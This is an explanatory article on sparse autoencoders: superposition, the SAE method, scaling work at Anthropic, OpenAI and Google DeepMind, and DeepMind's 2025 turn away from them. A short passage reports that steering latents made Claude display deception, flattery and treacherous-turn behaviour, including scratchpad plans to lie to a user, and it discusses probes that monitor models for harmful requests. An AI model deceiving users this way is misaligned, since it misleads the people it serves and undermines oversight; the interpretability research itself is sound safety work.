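# The rise of sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to deprioritise them

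## What a sparse autoencoder does and why researchers wanted one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents that activity with a few active units from a very large set, and researchers then try to work out what each unit stands for. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs by examining their inner workings. Between 2023 and 2024, it became the field's main tool for studying the internals of language models. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, deprioritised basic research on SAEs after they performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, continued to build on SAEs and did not announce a change in its own priorities until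 December 2026.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the list passed from layer to layer has 1,600 entries. Researchers picture this list as an arrow in a 1,600-dimensional space.

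Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a neural network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and watch what happens. But they have trouble saying what a neuron means. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can't tell just from seeing one fire which of its meanings applies.

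Most SAE work rests on an explanation that Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They assume that a model represents features, meaning concepts such as "this text is in Arabic script", and that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these extra directions to store more features than they have neurons. This causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Many features do seem to be sparse;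 few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network received a list of made-up features, compressed it into fewer numbers and then tried to restore the original. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept more features when they were rarer. When all five were usually present, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

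The ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, makes this possible. If two directions point away from each other, activity in one produces a negative reading on the other, which the ReLU sets to zero. A purely linear network has no such filter and gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and some researchers regard it as a useful description at best.

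Researchers wanted to list every feature in a model so that they could check the list for dangerous ones, and perhaps show that the model never deliberately deceives or manipulates. A complete list might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this goal "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream of the field. But a footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* had already pointed out that a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel, so the presence of a deception feature proves little. It would be more useful to show that no such feature takes part in certain computations, which requires knowing how the features connect as well as what they are.

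There seemed to be two ways to get the list, apart from mixtures of them. One was to train models without superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues tried this, forcing models to use very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case one. Superposition disappeared, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a small example. Suppose text comes in four equally common kinds, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right about A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on A and B alike, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. (It follows that a polysemantic neuron is no proof of superposition.)

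The other way was to take an ordinary model and find its feature directions after the fact. That is the job of an SAE.

### The method step by step

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In a sparse autoencoder the input has to pass through a middle layer in which almost every unit is zero. These units are the latents. In the standard design, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out as their baseline, the SAE takes an activation x and computes the latents f and then a rebuilt activation x′:

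f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts b_dec from x to centre the data, then compares the result with each row of the matrix W_enc. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It is large when the vectors point the same way. The encoder then adds an offset b_enc, which can serve as a threshold, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. There are usually several times as many latents as entries in x, and sometimes hundreds of times as many, but most should be zero on any one token.

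The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds b_dec back.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets, over a very large number of recorded activations, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty that grows as latents move away from zero. Researchers choose the number λ beforehand to set how much the penalty counts relative to the error. The two terms conflict because any latent that switches on to improve the copy also adds to the penalty. With λ at zero, an SAE could copy almost perfectly by using hundreds of latents on every token, but the latents would be no easier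 to interpret than the original neurons. If λ is very high, the total is lowest when every latent is off and the SAE returns b_dec each time.

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, and they call its average per token L0. But a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs something smooth, so they penalise the sum of the latents' values instead. This penalty pushes the values too low. Suppose only one latent matters for some activation, its correct value is 2, and λ is 0.2. At 2, the reconstruction error is zero and the penalty is 0.40. At 1.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a lower total of 0.39, so training settles on the wrong value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage. Their variant, the Gated SAE, reduces it by applying the penalty only to the decision whether a latent is on, not to its strength. Halving all the latents and doubling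 the decoder's directions would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers hold each decoder direction at length one.

### Three directions in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

Elhage and colleagues give this equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally common and equally important features. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. In this example, the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns both equal the directions, and there are no biases. The SAE therefore already has the true directions, and any error comes from the encoding.

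| Activation x | True strengths | Latents f | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 d2 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| d1 + d2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 d1 + d2 | (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| d1 + d2 + d3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

For x = 2 d2, the three dot products are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the SAE rebuilds x exactly. The overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time.

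For x = d1 + d2, each active feature lowers the other's reading by half a unit. The right latents activate, but at half strength, so only half of x is reconstructed. When one feature is twice as strong as the other, as in the third row, the weaker one disappears from the list, so a latent at zero doesn't guarantee that its feature is absent. In the last row, the three directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when no feature is present. The copy is perfect even though the list of latents is entirely wrong. No method could tell these two cases apart from the activation alone, which is why the approach depends on features being sparse.

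The second row is a different kind of failure, because the correct answer was available. Of all the ways to build d1 + d2 from these three directions with no negative strengths, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest sum. The encoder misses it because it has only one multiplication and one ReLU. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this row but break the first, where the latent would be 4 instead of 2. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder of this form can't recover every sparse combination if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. A slower method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation can recover combinations that the encoder misses. The paper illustrates this with three sources in two dimensions.

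Directions overlap less in real activation spaces than in the triangle. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and the average overlap between a direction and its closest neighbour was about 0.15, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But about 34 of their features were active at a time, so many small disturbances could add up.

SAEs belong to an older family of methods, dictionary learning, which represent data as sparse sums of learned directions. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed one of these methods, sparse coding, in the 1990s to study vision. According to *Position* (2025), an essay on what SAEs are good for, early SAEs learned to detect edges in images. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods and chose the SAE, knowing it was a weak algorithm, because it can handle billions of activations.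 They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access, since the model's layers are about as simple as an SAE's encoder.

### Linear probes and steering vectors

Researchers already had simpler ways to work with directions, and SAEs would later have to compete with them.

A linear probe detects one concept. To build one, researchers label texts by whether the concept is present, run them through the model and record the activations. They then fit a list of weights w so that the dot product of w and the activation vector x is high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind averages the dot product over all the tokens of a prompt, and the system flags the prompt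 if the average passes a threshold. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the language model already computes the activations. Google DeepMind has used this work to put probes into the public version of Gemini.

Training a linear probe also takes only tens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). But labelled conversations are scarce for exactly the concepts that people most want to monitor, so researchers usually have a language model write the examples. Even with more data, a probe can detect only concepts that someone was already looking for and could define precisely, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept, or information that is present in the activation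 but doesn't affect what the model does next.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour, whereas a probe only reads its activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made one by running a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracting the second activation from the first. They scaled the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer as the model generated text. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added to GPT-2-XL at the layer where it worked best, raised the share of outputs containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

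One pair of prompts is little to base a direction on, and a later method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that this method also adds the averaged difference at every token the model generates, whereas Turner and colleagues' method adds it at one position. Even so, how well steering works varies greatly between behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which steering was unreliable or had the opposite of the intended effect.

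Both tools require a person to name a concept and provide examples of it. An SAE needs neither, because it is trained to make x′ match x, which requires no labels. Any text can supply the training data. People name the latents afterwards, by reading the passages on which each one fires and looking for what they have in common. Each latent then serves as a detector, and its decoder direction as a candidate steering vector. A single training run might yield thousands of these, some of them for concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

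Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers because they can look for concepts that nobody has specified or labelled. When researchers already know the concept and have labelled examples, a probe can learn from the labels, which SAE training ignores. The probe should therefore detect the concept better, unless the SAE has found directions so close to the model's own that they make up for the lost information.

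### No answer key

If an SAE has a latent that fires on text about weddings, nobody can look up whether the language model has a matching feature, because training produces the model's weights without a list of the concepts in them. Elhage and colleagues could study superposition in their toy networks because they had invented the features themselves. They noted that real models have no such ground truth.

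Researchers also lack a settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. It could be any property that humans understand, but a model that predicts the shapes of proteins may rely on chemical structure that no human yet understands. They preferred the third definition, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still counted the lack of a clear account of features among the most significant open questions in the field. Many papers add to the confusion by also calling the latents of an SAE "features", which assumes that the latents match the model's features when this still needs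 to be shown.

Researchers also don't know how many features a model has, so they have to guess how many latents an SAE needs. An SAE with too few must leave out or merge features, while extra latents can end up representing distinctions that the model doesn't make.

Without a list of the true features to check against, researchers rely on indirect signs. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them. A measure of total information looked promising but did not track how readable the latents were. Instead, they read latents by hand, counted how often each one fired, checked the reconstruction error, and practised on toy models whose features they knew. None of these checks proves that an SAE has found the right features. An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still give a wrong list of features, as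 in the last row of the table. Sparsity can itself distort the latents, for instance through feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off where a more specific one represents the general feature instead.

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated the activations from 16,384 directions, with some features tending to occur together and others arranged in hierarchies (a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal), and trained five kinds of SAE on them. One design, which picks its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations well but did not learn the true directions. Another, which trains nested groups of latents so that general concepts come first, reconstructed the activations poorly but matched the true features best. No design recovered the features perfectly, even though the data was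 built so that features were directions that add together. SAEs depend on this assumption, which may not hold in language models.

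## From a one-layer model to Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma, 2023 to 2024

Early SAE researchers had no list of a model's true features to check against, so they tested whether latents were easier to explain than neurons. In autumn 2023, two groups working with very small models reported that they were. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each trained SAEs with a million latents or more, on models as large as GPT-4.

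### Two papers in autumn 2023

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They belonged to small organisations such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, and they studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Most of their SAEs read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, and the SAEs in the main comparison had twice as many latents as the list has entries.

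They scored the latents with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. GPT-4 reads five short passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes an explanation, for example "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then gets ten other passages, five where the latent fires strongly and five picked at random, and uses the explanation to guess how strongly the latent fires on each token. The latent's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. The first five latents from one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so the explanations were often only roughly accurate.

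Averaged over 150 latents, the scores were still far higher than those for single entries of the residual stream, random directions, or directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis. But the lead shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the SAEs scored about the same as independent component analysis. In the last layer they offered almost no improvement. SAEs may work less well there, or the scoring may underrate them, since late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

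The group also measured how much the SAE's copy left out, by putting it in place of the real activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, rose from 25 to 40. When the group varied the penalty λ, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural level of sparsity. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

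Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues chose a model with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from those neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

The researchers trusted human judgement more than any automatic score, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a reader sees only the passages that activate them most strongly. Jermyn therefore saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, divided into intervals, and rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis about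 it, while the median interval of a latent scored 12.

A second test used Claude instead of people. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then judged from the explanation alone whether that latent or neuron would make a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

A latent's effect on the next token is a useful test because SAEs aren't trained on it. One latent, for example, fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model was using that direction. No single neuron did the same job. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic among its twenty strongest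 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. An SAE trained on a second copy of the model, which differed only in its random starting point, produced a very similar latent, and the two latents' activity correlated at 0.91.

The latents could mostly reflect patterns in the text rather than what the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the rest fired on collections of text that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

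Bricken and colleagues also had to choose how many latents to give an SAE. With 512 latents, one fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, on base64 that decodes to readable text. With 16,384 there were many more. They called this feature splitting. They thought it made the choice of size less critical, since a small SAE would summarise what a large one gives in detail. It also meant that the features an SAE found depended on how many latents the researcher had chosen.

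When the 4,096-latent SAE's copy of the neurons' output replaced the original, the model kept 79% of the neurons' benefit to its predictions. With the largest SAE, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading much into these numbers because they expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percent would need more latents than the last. The human ratings came from one co-author and a small sample, and researchers who later rescored neurons found them closer to SAE latents than these ratings had suggested. Still, two groups had obtained similar results on different models using different scoring methods.

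### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic's main worry about the method was that it would not work on large models or would cost too much. Scaling it became a major priority for the interpretability team. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 21 May 2024) reported training three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

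To plan the runs, Anthropic used the SAE's training loss as a stand-in for quality and measured how it fell as computing power increased. The loss followed a smooth curve (a power law), which let the researchers work out in advance how to divide a given amount of computing power between more latents and longer training. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some of the charts, so outsiders could not tell how much computing power the SAEs had required.

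On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, where about 12 million of the 34 million latents were in use.

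The latent that made the paper famous fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It does so in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek as well as in English, and also on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had seen only text in training. To see what it does, the researchers clamped it, which means that they held its value at a number c of their choosing whatever the input. If f is the latent's ordinary value and d its decoder direction, the model continues from

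x_new = x + (c − f) · d

In most conversations f is zero, so the formula adds a fixed multiple of d to the activation. This is a steering vector, but one obtained without writing contrasting prompts. When c was set to ten times the highest observed value of f, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this altered model for a day as Golden Gate Claude.

Other latents were more abstract. One fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, Claude printed the result the code would have given without the bug.

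Setting a latent far above its natural maximum may push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue that such edits support claims about the edits, and that explaining the unmodified model takes further evidence. Templeton and colleagues had some of that evidence. They gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much this weakened the answer "Sacramento". The five latents with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. Most would have been hard to find by looking for strong activity. The California latent, for example, ranked 97th by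 strength. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found nothing of interest.

They also compared latents with neurons again. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most of the latents were not just copies of individual neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained 100 random latents better on average than 100 random neurons.

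The safety results drew the most interest outside the field. The researchers found latents for deception, flattery, security holes in code, biding one's time and treacherous turns, and clamping them produced the matching behaviour. Clamping a latent for secrecy made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. The paper warns that knowing about lies is different from telling them, and that its results do not show that any of the latents is useful for safety.

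Templeton and colleagues also made a small comparison with simpler methods. For a few concepts, they took the same few examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. This favours SAEs when a researcher has only one or a few examples, fewer than are normally used to train a probe, but they left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

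"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists many limitations. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in the training text. From this they estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents. They thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They were also unsure whether a lower loss was a good measure of what they cared about. They had used the ordinary penalty on the latents' values, which they believed did significant harm through shrinkage.

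### New activation rules

In 2024, researchers made the clearest progress on the problem of shrinkage. Three designs dealt with it by changing the rule that decides when a latent is on.

Suppose features A and B are present with strengths 3 and 1, while C and D are absent. Because the features' directions overlap, the encoder also produces small positive readings for C and D.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
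|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder's readings | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ReLU with an offset of −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A ReLU SAE sets C and D to zero by lowering all the readings. This also lowers A, and it cuts B in half. The penalty on the latents' values then reduces A and B further.

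In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Gated SAE, which does not apply the penalty to the latents' strengths. In July the same team simplified it into the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own threshold θ, learned in training. Values below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Using an approximate slope around the jump at θ let the team penalise the number of active latents directly instead of the sum of their values.

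OpenAI's answer was the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, presented in June 2024. It keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x′‖²

The loss has no sparsity term to shrink the values, and researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a good λ. But every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. A later variant, BatchTopK, lets the number vary between tokens by applying the limit to the whole batch. With k at 32 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 largest values in the batch, regardless of which tokens they belong to.

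Researchers compared these designs mainly by plotting reconstruction error against L0. An SAE counts as better if it has lower error than another with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents using several rules, and found that TopK beat the plain ReLU and was about as good as the Gated SAE. Its lead over the ReLU grew as they added latents. They also put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much its predictions worsened. TopK did better on this test than all the other rules they tried, including the Gated SAE.

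Researchers who used this measure already knew its weakness. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could assign a separate latent to every possible activation, and so reconstruct everything perfectly while explaining nothing. Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but the example shows that a better position on the chart need not mean better latents. Google DeepMind's team later regretted relying on this metric. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. A larger k normally gives a more accurate reconstruction, so someone judging by reconstruction error alone could have picked the worse SAE. The last row of the table shows how false readings arise when k is too high.

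### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used the TopK rule to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features that the model had not yet narrowed down to a next-token prediction.

OpenAI's researchers had much less trouble with dead latents than Anthropic. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died in some trials. To reduce this, they initialised each latent's encoder and decoder with the same direction, and they added a second training signal that brings dead latents back into use by training them to reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed. In their largest SAE, 7% of latents were dead.

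OpenAI's team also proposed a stricter measure of the copy's quality. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the copy, the model predicted text only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. On an older measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That measure compares the damage from the copy with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero, which harms the model so much that even a poor copy scores well. (The 79% in *Towards Monosemanticity* came from a milder version, which set only the neurons to zero.) The 10% result was sobering for anyone who hoped to check a frontier model for dangerous features, because the SAE had left out much of what separates GPT-4 from a far weaker model.

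Adding latents reduced the error, but the curve that best fitted the results levelled off above zero, which suggested that some error would remain however large the SAE became. Gao and colleagues thought this remaining error might come from structure of another kind in the activations, or from plain noise. Larger language models also needed SAEs with more latents to reach the same error.

The researchers did not regard low error as the final aim, so they also tried other tests. One used 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best separated the two classes. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single entries of the residual stream. Single entries are a weak baseline, though, and the test did not include a linear probe, which would have been a stronger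 one because it reads all the entries together.

The team was also wary of explanations that scored well. One neuron-scoring study had found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it fires on every "stop" still got a high score, because the score depended mainly on covering the right cases and hardly dropped for covering wrong ones. This problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. Testing for it with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a cheaper method that describes latents as patterns of words.

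### Gemma Scope

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI could work with the activations of Claude or GPT-4. Google DeepMind instead trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone could download. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released the collection, *Gemma Scope*, in the summer of 2024. It contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. The SAEs cover every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of the one with 27 billion. The smallest SAEs have about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million.

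Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which is more than 20 million gigabytes. A university group could not have paid for that. Most of the SAEs were trained on activations from the base models, the versions before any training as a chat assistant, so researchers who wanted to study refusals or flattery in a chatbot had to hope that the latents carried over to the chat models.

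### How the field grew

Templeton and colleagues say the two 2023 papers led to a flurry of further work. By May 2024, this included SAEs for a model that plays the board game Othello, for image models and for the outputs of attention (the part of a language model that moves information between tokens), as well as open SAEs for GPT-2.

The most systematic count of papers, by Lamsiyah and colleagues, covers 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They caution that these figures describe their selection and not the field's growth. The counts for the early years are too low because they searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and dated each study by its final version, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts under 2025. Even so, 119 of the 138 studies date from 2025 or later, and much of the published literature appeared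 after Google DeepMind had deprioritised sparse autoencoders.

Author lists give a rough idea of the staff involved. Anthropic's October 2023 paper has 24 authors and its successor has 26. The 26 include Cunningham, first author of the other group's September 2023 paper, who had begun working with Anthropic within eight months of it. Gao and colleagues' paper came from the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The paper's nine authors include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team.

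SAEs were easy for newcomers to try. Cunningham's group trained one on a small model in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and their code was public. Gao and colleagues also released their code, along with a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. After *Gemma Scope*, a student could skip the training and start with the latents. Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a latent fires, let visitors search and steer without writing any code.

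Progress on SAEs was also easy to measure. Someone with an idea for a new activation rule could train an SAE, plot its error against L0, and see the same day whether the curve lay below the previous best. Most questions in interpretability have no such clear measure, and having one helps a lot when a researcher needs a first publication. Training programmes also helped people get started. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, supported Cunningham's work on the 2023 paper.

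### Warnings before 2025

Several people pointed out problems during the boom. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee compared an SAE's reconstruction of an activation with a random vector equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the language model's predictions more. An SAE's errors therefore disproportionately affect information the model uses, and the size of an error understates its effect on the predictions.

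Another warning came from the Othello model. Researchers had already used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations, so they knew roughly which features an SAE should find, which they don't know for language models. In 2024, a blogger who writes as Robert AIZI looked for 180 known board features among an SAE's latents and found 9. This was an early case of simple probes recovering information that an SAE mostly missed, though in a small game-playing model.

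Others doubted whether latents were the right units. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), by Evan Anders and colleagues, showed that an SAE can learn a combination of features instead of the individual features. If colours and shapes vary independently, it may learn "blue square" and "red circle" instead of each colour and shape separately. The sparsity penalty favours this mistake because one latent for the pair is sparser than two separate ones. Templeton and colleagues cite all three criticisms, so the leading group knew of them by May 2024.

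Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had made a different complaint in February 2023, before either of the first two papers. He argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that the field relied too much on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and that it should judge its tools by whether they help engineers do something useful. On 5 May 2024 he published a list of predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. He thought the paper would very likely contain striking examples and demonstrations of steering, but was unlikely to use an SAE to find and fix a new fault in a model or to beat established methods at a practical task.

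*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared sixteen days later, with the examples and the steering but without the practical successes. Casper praised its experiments but wrote that it had fallen short even of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that Anthropic's approach to interpretability was better explained by "safety washing", which means presenting work as more useful for safety than it is, than by practical safety work. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it had not shown its latents to be useful for safety. But he was right that no one had yet shown an SAE outperforming the simpler tools at a task people cared about.

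## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests and its decision, March 2025

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had designed two of the new activation rules and released *Gemma Scope*, so it had a large stake in SAEs. It then ran the kind of comparison that Casper had said was missing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, an informal post collecting several pieces of work they didn't consider suited to a paper. The eight authors include Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and Arthur Conmy. In the main experiment, the team tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe did this almost perfectly, and SAEs did worse. The team also announced in the post that it was turning away from basic SAE research.

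### Why the team wanted a practical task

The researchers started from the problem that there was no known list of a model's concepts to check SAEs against. They thought that SAEs were clearly picking up far more structure than chance would produce, but typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia would activate latents that had no clean explanation. They had also stopped believing that SAEs in their current form came close to listing a model's true concepts. Weak activity in a latent often seemed to mean nothing, absorption distorted the latents, and they were unsure whether a set of true concepts existed.

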